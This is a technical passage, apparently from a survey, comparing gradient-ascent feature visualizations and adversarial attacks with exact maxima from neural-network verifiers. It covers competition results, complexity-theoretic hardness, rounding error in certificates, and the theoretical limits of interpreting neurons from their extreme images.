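*Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) uses the chain rule to show that gradient descent updates a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, its weights therefore keep their random starting values. The solver still makes that pixel white whenever its score r_p is positive. Since the score is a mixture of these random weights, about half of such pixels should turn white, in no particular pattern.

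The hypothesis depends on black pixels being 0 and on training without a penalty on large weights. If the software first subtracts the average brightness, black is no longer 0 and the weights change. *The staircase property* (2021) proves that one training method with such a penalty sets the weights from always-zero units to exactly zero. Fischetti and Jo used pixels from 0 to 1, and neither they nor the three students mention a weight penalty, so the conditions seem to hold.

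Networks can classify digits without these pixels. *Lightweight Neural Networks* (2017) describes a digit classifier that has the same layer sizes as Linkola's and in which 82.5 per cent of the weights are zero. The pixels it did not use were all in the outer rows and columns, and it was still 94.6 per cent accurate.

To test the hypothesis, one could lower the upper limit from 1 to 0 for every pixel that is black in all training images, then solve again. If the border was the main source of noise, the rest of the image should now be easier to read. If the middle still looks random, the border was only part of the problem. The drop in the maximum would also show how much of the original activation came from pixels that carried no information during training. One could also retrain the network from different random weights and check whether the border changes completely while the middle stays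 similar.

### Can eight-neuron layers stand for larger networks?

A layer of eight neurons has to pass on everything the network needs to tell ten digits apart. It has too few neurons to have one for each digit, so most neurons probably combine evidence about several digits, and an image that maximizes such a neuron may not show any single digit. Wider layers leave more room for specialized neurons but don't guarantee them.

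The score formula also shows that the optimal images for all the hidden neurons in an 8-8-8 network depend on the same eight maps of first-layer weights. If those maps look like noise, the images for later neurons probably will too. Two dozen unreadable images from one such network are therefore much weaker evidence than two dozen from separate networks.

Convolutional networks, which most feature visualization studies use, differ even more. A fully connected network learns a separate weight for every pixel, with no constraint that neighbouring pixels have similar weights. A convolutional filter applies the same few weights across the whole image, so nearly all of them receive updates from the middle even if the border is always black. A convolutional network can also easily have more ReLUs than the image has pixels, in which case the corner argument no longer limits the number of grey pixels.

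The small-network results therefore show that an exact maximum can be unreadable, but not how often this happens in the networks people usually visualize. Maximizing the 48 hidden neurons in Linkola's network as well as its ten outputs, over the same pixel range, would show whether its clearer images came from the wider layers or from the choice of output neurons.

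## How far gradient search falls short in related problems

Several groups have compared gradient search with the proven optimum on related problems, such as attacking image classifiers and checking that a network respects a safety limit. Most of their searches covered a small region around one input, whereas feature visualization starts from noise and may search the whole pixel range.

### The smallest change that fools a classifier

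Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, looked for the smallest change to a handwritten digit that makes a network classify it as a chosen wrong digit. Because this is a minimization, a search that gets stuck returns a larger change than necessary. They tested 90 problems, pairing each of ten images with nine wrong labels. The network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and was 97 per cent accurate.

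For each problem, they first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient method. They then used a complete verifier to check whether a smaller change would also succeed, and bisection to find the smallest such change to within 0.001. When they measured a change by the largest alteration to any pixel, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 problems. On these, the smallest successful change was on average 11.6 per cent smaller than the one the attack had found.

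They repeated the test on a network trained to resist attacks. The verifier finished 81 problems, again with an average improvement of 11.6 per cent. When they measured changes by the sum over all pixels, it finished 64 problems on this network, with an average improvement of about 6 per cent.

Many failures were much larger than these averages, with the optimum 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's result. The failures also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the optimum was between 21 and 47 per cent smaller, depending on the wrong label. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the best solution for most labels. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly toward the known optimum, gradient descent reached that optimum much more often. The starting point was therefore a large part of the problem, but choosing such a start requires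 already knowing the optimum.

The finished problems were probably the easier ones. On the ordinary network, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 on the 38 finished problems and 0.063 on all 90, which implies an average of about 0.078 on the 52 that ran out of time. The verifier therefore tended to finish when it had a smaller region to search.

### Exact maxima for aircraft networks

The comparison by Strong and colleagues is closer to feature visualization, because they maximized an output over a fixed set of inputs. They tested three gradient methods:

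- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, which moves every input to the edge of its allowed range in the direction given by the gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves any input that leaves its range back to the edge.
- L-BFGS also uses the change in the gradient between steps to estimate how the function curves.

One set of 180 problems used networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a 16 × 8 pixel camera image. These networks had 32, 64 or 128 ReLUs, and the task was to maximize the predicted distance from the centre line over small changes to a training image. The other 180 problems used 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Here the input ranges covered a whole class of encounters, and the task was to maximize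 the difference between two outputs.

Three exact methods found the true maxima, with a limit of two hours per problem. One of them, MIPVerify, uses a mixed-integer program, and the other two use the Marabou verifier.

| Exact method | Taxiway: solved of 180 | Taxiway: average time when solved | Collision avoidance: solved of 180 | Collision avoidance: average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
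| MIPVerify | 180 | 18 s | 90 | 13 s |
| Marabou with bisection | 120 | 169 s | 82 | 1,310 s |
| MarabouOpt | 126 | 49 s | 97 | 638 s |

The gradient methods had median times of 0.13 seconds for FGSM, 0.19 for PGD and 0.35 for L-BFGS. One L-BFGS run took 5,893 seconds, which Strong and colleagues blame on a fault in their implementation.

L-BFGS came closest to the true maxima. Strong and colleagues concluded that gradient methods may often be "close enough" when nobody needs a guarantee, but they also found some substantial gaps. They show the gaps only in a scatter plot, so readers can't calculate an average shortfall or tell how often a method reached the maximum. The plot also leaves out every problem that no exact method solved.

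L-BFGS's advantage matters for visualization because the usual methods rely on plain gradient steps. Before calling a solver, one could run L-BFGS from the finished image to look for a higher activation, which would take little compute.

### How often an attack misses

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* counts how often gradient search fails, not by how much. For each digit in a test set, an exact solver determined whether any change within a set limit per pixel would make the network mislabel it, and PGD searched for such a change. The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist changes up to the limit in its row. The last column leaves out digits that the network mislabels without any change, since these need no search.

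| Limit per pixel | Mislabelled without any change | Mislabelled, as found by PGD | Mislabelled, exact | Share of successful changes that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD missed more as the region grew, but the rows also differ in training, so the table can't separate the two effects.

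The paper explains the misses by basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which the search climbs to a given solution. With one random start, PGD's chance of success equals the share of the region that lies in the basin of some successful change. When the smallest successful change is close to the limit, few successful changes fit inside the region and their basins tend to be small. The measurements were consistent with this. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough, and its success rate fell sharply as the required change approached the limit.

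A search can miss an attack even when it comes close to the true maximum. An attack succeeds when the margin of a wrong label over the right one rises above zero. If the true maximum of that margin is 0.01, a search that stops at −0.01 fails, though it is only 0.02 short. Many of the misses near the limit may be similarly small.

For one network in the paper, PGD found that 11.5 per cent of digits were vulnerable. The solver raised this to 14.4 per cent but could not settle every case, so it proved only that the true figure was at most 30.8 per cent. PGD therefore missed at least a fifth of the vulnerable digits and perhaps more than half.

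### Problems on which gradient search had already failed

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes three sets of competition problems left over from failed gradient searches.

For the first, the designers attacked two small vision transformers with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each. They removed every image that an attack succeeded on or a quick bound could settle, and kept 200 of the rest. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 125 of these had no successful attack, and no tool found one for the other 75. The thorough restarts had therefore left few attacks to find, at least where each pixel could change by only 1/255.

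The second set concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers adjusted the 69 problems until a simple PGD attack found no violation. α,β-CROWN still found violations in five and proved that 58 had none.

The third set, SoundnessBench, contains 50 problems in which the designers hid counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but its developers also designed the set. The verifier NeuralSAT found 30 and in 12 cases wrongly reported that the property held. CORA found none and made the same error in 18 cases. The set shows that a network can have high outputs that gradient search rarely reaches, but not how common such outputs are in networks that were not designed to hide them.

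### Mistaking a failed search for a proof

One competitor, SobolBox, relied on search even when it reported that a property held. In 2025 it spread sample inputs evenly over the allowed region, then pushed the most extreme outputs further with L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that keeps inputs within set ranges. It took the results as the network's full output range. If no value in this range broke the property, SobolBox usually reported that the property held. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

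The method treats the activation reached as the true maximum. According to a description of the 2026 version that Ladner and colleagues include, the computed range lies inside the true one, so it can't rule out a violation.

This went badly on safeNLP, where SobolBox received 403 penalties. safeNLP is a set of 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences. Each network has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The task in each problem is to determine, within 20 seconds, whether every point in a box around a sentence and its rephrasings receives the same label.

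Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for counterexamples, because rounding can make a counterexample valid on one computer and invalid on another. The count of 403 penalties comes from the scoring with the tolerance. Without it, there were only 21 penalties, and the competition accepted 382 more of SobolBox's reports that a property held.

Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance can penalize a correct answer, because slightly looser constraints may allow a violation that the original ones exclude. But most of the 382 answers were probably wrong. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems without a penalty and found that the property held in 433. SobolBox reported that it held in at least 795, so at least 362 of its reports contradict α,β-CROWN. SoundnessBench provides similar evidence. Every problem in it has a counterexample by design,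 yet without the tolerance, the competition accepted all 30 wrong answers from NeuralSAT and CORA.

It is also unlikely that hundreds of true maxima lay within a millionth of the threshold. Extreme outputs tend to occur where most inputs are at the limit of their allowed range, so rounding may have pushed the other tools' counterexamples just outside that range. Kaulen and colleagues do not confirm this explanation.

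SobolBox found a violation in only 215 of the 647 problems in which α,β-CROWN found one. Four other tools each found at least 636, so most of these violations were not especially hard to find, and SobolBox's result is a poor estimate of how often a good gradient search fails. SobolBox did better on networks with fewer inputs, finding all 17 known violations in a set of networks with two inputs and 43 of 47 in the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. Samples that cover a region well in five dimensions are very sparse in 30, and an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

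### What carries over to feature visualization

None of these studies measured a feature visualization, so the expected direction of each effect below is an inference.

The larger input domain should usually increase the shortfall, because it leaves more ReLUs unstable. In the first network in the table on missed attacks, an average of only about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs were unstable at a limit of 0.1. If none were unstable, the output would be linear in the pixels, and FGSM would find the exact maximum in its single step. Each additional unstable ReLU can add a bend to the output, which may create another local maximum.

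The three-ReLU neuron from the branch-and-bound example shows how the size of the search region matters. If its pixel can move by at most 0.1 from x = 0.1, the activation falls steadily from 1 to 0.2 across the region, and gradient ascent finds the maximum of 1 from any start. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the maximum is 2, and gradient ascent misses it from half of all starts. A smaller region can also make the search harder, because gradient ascent can get stuck at an edge that lies on a slope leading to a higher peak outside the region.

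One could measure this effect on a small network by widening the region in steps while keeping the neuron and the search the same. For the digit classifiers with three layers of eight neurons, exact solvers handle the full pixel range in about a second, so the series would take little computation.

Gradient search probably does worse when it starts from noise. An attack starts from a real photograph, on which the network's later neurons respond roughly as they did in training. Noise may also leave the target neuron off, which is one possible reason for the failures of Fischetti and Jo's gradient searches. Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of the first steps can determine which peak the search reaches.

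Adding random restarts can't make the best image found worse, but it may improve it only slightly. A few restarts are enough for the three-ReLU neuron, but not for the sum of 784 one-pixel functions, whose maximum is 768. Each pixel in the sum has its own chance of going the wrong way, and no realistic number of restarts gets them all right. The best of 1,000 starts would reach about 463, and the best of a million about 483.

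Random starts are also more alike than they seem. If each of 784 pixels is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average brightness of the image is nearly always between 0.47 and 0.53, so even many random starts will rarely include a mostly dark or mostly light image. Starting from varied photographs as well as noise would cover more of the domain. The 1,000 restarts on the vision transformers worked well, but they searched a region so small that all the starts were nearly the same picture.

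Some differences should make visualization easier. Attacks usually target the output scores, which depend on every ReLU in the network, whereas a hidden neuron depends only on the layers before it. A convolutional neuron at one position also depends on only part of the image, and that part may be no larger than the inputs in some of these studies.

The measured shortfalls may also be too low even for attacks, because they come from problems that a solver could finish. Those problems probably have fewer unstable ReLUs than the ones it couldn't, which gives a search fewer places to get stuck. The shortfall may be largest for the neurons whose true maximum nobody can compute.

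Regularization should increase the shortfall in plain activation, but it could either increase or reduce search failure, measured on the regularized score. A penalty may remove noisy peaks, and random shifts may carry the search past small ones. But a penalty can also leave a poor peak in place, as it did in the one-pixel example. Attack studies provide little evidence on this, because an attack doesn't need to make an image look natural.

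## Where exact solving stops: size, input range and rounding error

The exact maxima described so far come from small networks or from searches close to a single input. Most feature visualization studies use larger networks and let every pixel vary over its full range. Both make exact solving harder, and pixel range often matters more than network size.

### What complexity theory rules out

For ReLU networks, deciding whether any image in the input domain raises the target neuron above a value t is NP-complete. A method that always decided this quickly could also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. If such an image exists, it is itself a short proof, which anyone can check by running it through the network. A certified upper bound requires proving that no such image exists, and nobody knows a way to keep that proof short in general.

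One problem set in the 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, consists of 100 logic puzzles converted into networks with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the whole puzzle. Deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is NP-complete, yet four verifiers solved all 100 networks, which had up to 100 inputs. NP-completeness limits how well a method can scale on the hardest networks, but many individual networks are still easy to solve.

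In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problem becomes manageable when the network has few inputs or few layers. They studied positivity, the question of whether a network f with d inputs and ℓ layers has any input x with f(x) > 0. The last layer is a weighted sum without a ReLU, so f has the same form as a hidden neuron's pre-activation, and f is positive for some input exactly when that neuron can fire. If the neuron can't fire, its activation is zero for every image and there is nothing to visualize.

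Limiting pixels to a box around zero, such as −1 to 1, does not make the problem easier, even though the hardness result is stated for inputs of any size. The result also holds for networks without biases, where shrinking an input shrinks the output by the same factor. Any input that makes the neuron fire therefore still does so after it is shrunk to fit the box.

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a puzzle about a graph whose nodes are split into k groups. The puzzle is to pick one node from each group so that every two picks are joined by a line. Froese and colleagues build a network with one input per group, whose value picks the node. For each node, three ReLUs produce a narrow spike of height 1 at the value that picks it. For each joined pair, three more produce a ridge of height 1 where two inputs pick that pair. With three groups, the output reaches 6 if the puzzle has a solution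 (3 for the nodes and 3 for the pairs), and at most 5 if it doesn't. Every choice of three nodes is a local maximum, so gradient ascent would stop at whichever one it reached first.

The most direct exact method is to enumerate the network's linear regions, layer by layer, and solve a linear program in each. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per layer, the running time grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d). A single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 19 trillion with ten.

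A much better method would keep d out of the exponent. Extra inputs would multiply the running time by some factor, but the time would grow with network size at the same rate, say n³, for any number of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d, which is strong evidence that no such method exists. W[1], W[2] and so on are classes of increasingly hard problems, and researchers widely believe that even W[1] contains problems that no such method can solve. Each additional layer moves positivity up one class.

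They also prove a more specific limit under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. The exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs when the number of layers is fixed, and in proportion to the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. Enumeration is therefore essentially optimal in the worst case.

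Approximating the maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound of at most twice, or even a thousand times, the true maximum for every network.

Training doesn't normally produce the carefully placed spikes that these proofs use, so the theorems don't predict how long a solver will take on a trained neuron, which has to be measured.

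### What solvers have managed in practice

In 2017, Fischetti and Jo searched over the full pixel range for the smallest change to an image that fools a digit classifier. Each problem took an hour or more for networks with 104 hidden neurons in eight layers or 186 in six. Even among their smaller networks, the number of cases the solver examined with tightened bounds rose steeply, from an average of 552 for 24 hidden neurons to 68,563 for 54. Such searches are usually harder than maximizing a hidden neuron.

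The networks in the 2026 competition are far larger. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of image problems. In each problem, a verifier must either prove that limited changes to an image can't alter the label or find one that does.

| Networks | Parameters | Allowed change | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image; size not stated | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 (100%) |
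| Two CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | Not stated | 100 s | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | Not stated | 100 s | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 per pixel value | 100 s | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |

Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the allowed changes for the first three sets. The limit is 1/255 for another set of TinyImageNet networks in the competition, and 2/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10 networks.

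The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsolved for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers also removed from the last three sets the problems that simple bound propagation could solve, so the shares solved would probably be higher for randomly chosen photographs.

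Another verifier, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 transformer problems, but the competition accepts such a report unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The designers had already excluded images for which a thorough gradient attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" could have scored 100 per cent. ACT settled only 24.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Its transformer answers may all be right, but α,β-CROWN's 61.5 per cent is the safer estimate of what verifiers can prove.

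### Why the full pixel range is harder

A change of 1/255 in either direction covers less than 1 per cent of a pixel's range. Most ReLUs are either always on or always off within such a small region.

For example, the first-layer neuron with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.3 has a pre-activation of 0.45 when all three pixels are 0.5. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the pre-activation stays between 0.1 and 0.8, so the ReLU is always on. If each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the pre-activation ranges from −1.3 to 2.2, so the ReLU is unstable.

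*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports how the number of unstable ReLUs relates to solving time. All five networks in the table classify handwritten digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Time per image, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | To have tight linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
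| Small convolutional | To have tight linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | On attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200 | On attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 | To have tight semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long to solve as the one with 48,064, although the two had similar numbers of unstable ReLUs. Solving time therefore depends on more than the number of unstable ReLUs, but it correlates much better with that number than with the total number of ReLUs.

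Over the full pixel range, many more ReLUs become unstable. A first-layer ReLU is then stable only if its bias outweighs the sum of its positive weights or the sum of its negative weights. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so its ReLUs are either all stable or all unstable, except at the edges of the image. The small convolutional network has 16 first-layer filters, each applied at 14 × 14 positions. If no filter has a large enough bias, all 3,136 first-layer ReLUs are unstable, compared with an average of 121 in the whole network when pixels could change by 0.1. In later layers, the loose ranges from the first layer accumulate and make more ReLUs appear unstable.

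No published work appears to list full-range bounds for the neurons of a larger image network. The closest measurement comes from an experiment in *Evaluating Robustness* on the small convolutional network with tight linear bounds. The verifier first computed every ReLU's range over all images with pixels from 0 to 1, then searched only the usual region around each photograph. The average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of cases from about 2 to 650. The looser ranges alone caused this increase, on a network whose training had made it easy to verify. To check a visualization over the full domain, the solver would also have to search all of those images.

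Computing those ranges took 3,593 seconds, about an hour, on eight processor cores. The top of each unstable neuron's range is a certified upper bound, so this run produced the bounds needed to calculate a certified gap for thousands of neurons. However, the bounds come from linear relaxations and may be very loose. The paper does not report their values, so readers can't compare them with the activations that gradient ascent reaches.

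Verifiers can handle the full input range when there are few inputs. In one competition set, networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, had to satisfy a property for all inputs between −2 and 2, and five verifiers solved all 32 problems. In another, small control networks with two to six inputs had to meet safety conditions in every state they could encounter, and three verifiers solved all 12 problems. This fits the theory, in which the number of inputs appears in the exponent, and even a 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs.

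### Checks that are still feasible

Early convolutional neurons are the best candidates for a full check because they depend on only a small patch of the image. In the small convolutional network, both convolutional layers use 4 × 4 filters with a stride of 2. A second-layer neuron takes its input from 4 × 4 positions of 16 filters, or 256 ReLUs, which depend on a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. Its mixed-integer program has 100 pixels and at most 256 binary variables. One solution covers every position of a filter except those near the edges, so 32 programs, one per filter, cover the layer apart from those positions. A neuron in the next layer, which is fully connected, depends on all 4,704 convolutional ReLUs.

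Nobody appears to have published solving times for these neurons. A program with 256 binary variables is larger than the ones that took Fischetti and Jo an hour to solve in 2017. But only one layer of ReLUs comes before the target, so simple interval arithmetic gives their exact ranges, which removes one source of slack. If the solver finishes, the certificate covers every image in the domain, but it does not apply to neurons in later layers, whose visualizations are usually harder to interpret.

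For a deeper neuron, one can search a small box around the finished visualization, such as all images in which every pixel is within 1/255 of its value in the visualization. The solver then either proves that no image in the box has a higher activation or returns one that does. One can widen the box until the solver runs out of time and report the largest box it certified.

In the branch-and-bound example, the three-ReLU neuron has an activation of 1 at the visualization, x = 0, and no pixel value up to 0.625 gives a higher one. A solver could therefore certify a box that covers more than half of the domain, although the true maximum is 2, at x = 0.75. This kind of certificate shows that the search did not stop just short of a nearby peak, but it gives no upper bound for images outside the box.

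Boxes around visualizations may also be harder to solve than the competition's boxes around photographs. The slope is constant inside a linear region, so a search can reach a peak only where some ReLUs switch between on and off, or where pixels reach their limits. ReLUs that switch exactly at the visualization are unstable in any box around it, however small.

Another option is to search only images described by a few numbers, such as the strengths of five fixed patterns added to a base image. This keeps the problem piecewise linear and reduces it to five inputs. The simplest case is a blend between two images, such as visualizations of the same neuron from different starts. One can find the exact maximum along the line between them by locating every point where a ReLU switches. Even this can become slow in very deep networks, since Froese and colleagues prove that positivity with a single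 input is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow.

An image generator also defines such a family. In one set of competition problems, a generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle, up to 64 × 64 pixels, and a second network evaluates the picture. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, though each let the five numbers vary only over small ranges. An upper bound certified this way holds only for images in the family, not for the whole domain. But if the solver finds an image in the family that respects the pixel limits and has a higher activation than the visualization, this proves that the visualization falls short of the maximum over the whole domain too.

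Researchers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The two small convolutional networks in the table above have the same architecture, but verifying the one trained to keep the linear bounds tight took 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 136 for the other. The same training method let the solver settle all but 0.31 per cent of the problems for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. But that network mislabelled 73 per cent of the unchanged photographs.

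A newer training method in the 2026 competition shows a similar trade-off. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist changes of 2/255, labelled 83.5 per cent of photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of the test problems. Another with the same architecture, trained to resist changes of 8/255, labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1.3 per cent, even though the regions were four times as wide. Maxima proved for such networks don't show how well gradient ascent works on ordinary ones, whose neurons may respond to different things. These training methods also target small changes to photographs, so many of the ReLUs they stabilize may be unstable over the full pixel range.

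Undecided neurons can greatly change the result of an audit. Suppose someone checks 50 randomly chosen neurons, proves that 30 visualizations are within the tolerance, and gets no decision on the other 20. Between 0 and 40 per cent of the visualizations in the sample are then poor, but reporting only the 30 would suggest that none are.

### Rounding error

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but solvers and networks both use rounded numbers, which can affect a check in several ways.

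Mixed-integer solvers accept solutions that satisfy the constraints only approximately. Suppose a solver treats δ = 0.00001 as zero in the constraint y ≤ uδ, where u is the upper bound on a ReLU's output y. A ReLU that should be off can then output 0.01 if u = 1,000, or 1 if u = 100,000. Tight bounds therefore improve accuracy as well as speed. These errors allow solutions that the real network can't produce, so they tend to raise the solver's maximum. Running the network on the solver's image reveals the error.

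Rounding in the bound calculation can put the "certified" upper bound below the true maximum. The 32-bit floating-point numbers that many networks use have about seven significant digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. If a neuron adds 16,777,216, a pixel with value 1 and −16,777,216 in that order, the result is 0, but it is 1 if the two large numbers are added first.

An attacker could exploit this by building a network that multiplies the result by 1,000. A verifier that adds the numbers in the first order could certify a maximum of 0, while the same network outputs 1,000 on a computer that uses the second order. A complete verifier, which would never be wrong in exact arithmetic, can therefore issue a false proof. This attack needs weights or biases of extremely different sizes, which anyone can look for before relying on a certificate.

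For an ordinary trained network, rounding is usually a much smaller problem than bound slack. Near an activation of 300, about the level Linse and colleagues reached on ResNet18, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.00003 apart. Rounding errors add up over many layers, but they are unlikely to explain a certified gap of 10 per cent. They matter most when a visualization is claimed to be exactly optimal, or when the activation and the bound are almost equal.

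Rounding had already affected the results of the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues scored both with and without a tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly. The organizers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of the same software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can prove another tool wrong. If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers can't use the counterexample to penalize a tool that reported the opposite.

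The same rule would suit feature visualization. A better image would have to satisfy the pixel limits exactly, and an improvement smaller than the tolerance would not prove that the visualization fell short of the maximum. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so different software could still produce a different result in borderline cases.

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one among more than 3,000 problems. These counts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organizers' check. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, had none and finished second overall. If two separately written verifiers give similar bounds for a neuron, a programming error is less likely, but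 both may have the same kinds of rounding error.

A simple test of a certified bound is to run the network on many photographs and gradient-ascent images and check that no activation exceeds the bound. ACT includes a check of this kind, which compares the network's values on sample inputs with the ranges the verifier computed. If a value falls outside the bound by more than rounding could explain, the bound is wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the bound is correct, because the samples may not include any input that violates it.

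A stricter remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers state that their verifier's results stay valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. For bounds from α,β-CROWN's method, one could also save the final list of cases, with the α's and β's for each, and have a second program recompute the bounds with exact fractions. That program would only need to confirm that the cases cover the whole domain and that every bound is correct, without repeating the search. The competition doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

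## What a gap says about reading a neuron from its picture

People who read a neuron from its picture assume that the picture shows what activates the neuron most, and that this tells them what the neuron does in general. An exact solver can test only the first assumption, so a correct certificate can support conclusions about the neuron's maximum but leaves the second assumption untested.

### A small shortfall

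If the certified gap is within the tolerance, the visualization is close enough to optimal, but other images with nearly the same activation may look very different. For the earlier first-layer neuron with 392 large weights and 392 tiny ones, inverting every pixel with a tiny weight barely lowers the activation but changes half the picture. A neuron can also have separate peaks of almost equal height, and a solver can prove one image optimal without finding the others.

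A small shortfall also leaves open how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, most of which activate it far less than the visualization does.

### What the extremes leave open

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a reader could predict from perfect visualizations. In its theoretical part, pixels and activations both lie between 0 and 1. The reader receives an image that minimizes the activation, an image that maximizes it, and the activation on each, all of which an exact solver could supply in two runs. The reader then uses a fixed rule to predict the activation f(x) on every other image x.

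Their Proposition 1 describes a trivial rule, which is always to predict the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum. The activation never leaves this range, so the error is at most half of it:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Theorem 1 proves that for any rule and any function f, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error. This holds for neural networks in general and for piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. It also holds for functions that only rise, or only fall, as pixels get brighter.

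Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of telling whether the activation on a given image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, every rule again gives a wrong answer on some image for some function with the same extremes as f.

Two networks with a single pixel, adapted from the proof, show why:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

g(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The neurons f and g both have their minimum of 0 at black and their maximum of 1 at white. But f stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises, while g reaches 1 at mid-grey and stays there. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both neurons at mid-grey, so the prediction will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Even a guess about whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum will be wrong for one neuron. A visualization that shows white would have a shortfall of zero for both.

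These functions have ties, since f is also 0 at dark grey and g is also 1 at light grey, but the argument also works without them. If one function rises slowly to 0.1 at mid-grey and the other rises quickly to 0.9, black and white are the only extremes, and the functions still differ by 0.8 at mid-grey.

Even if we know the function is convex, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range. A limit on the function's steepness helps only if the limit is strict. For example, with one pixel, Theorem 1 still holds if the function is allowed to be twice as steep as a straight line between its extremes.

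The extremes may not determine a weighted sum of even two pixels. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 when only the second pixel is white and a maximum of 1 when only the first is. But when both pixels are white, x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this ambiguity comes from the pixel limits and that regularization could remove it. If the image has a fixed length instead, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, the image that maximizes the activation is proportional to the weights. The two extreme activations then give the bias and the scale of the weights, so the reader can recover the function.

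### Are trained neurons more predictable?

The theorems describe the worst case. They show only that a rule must fail on at least one image for at least one function with the same extremes, so it could still be right about nearly every photograph for nearly every trained neuron. Training might also favour neurons whose activation changes gradually between the extremes.

Geirhos and colleagues extend Theorem 1 to networks that fit their training data as well as possible, but the proof chooses the training data to produce the counterexample, so it doesn't show that training on photographs leads to such neurons. They reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. They write that how often it does so is an open problem, and that solving it would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

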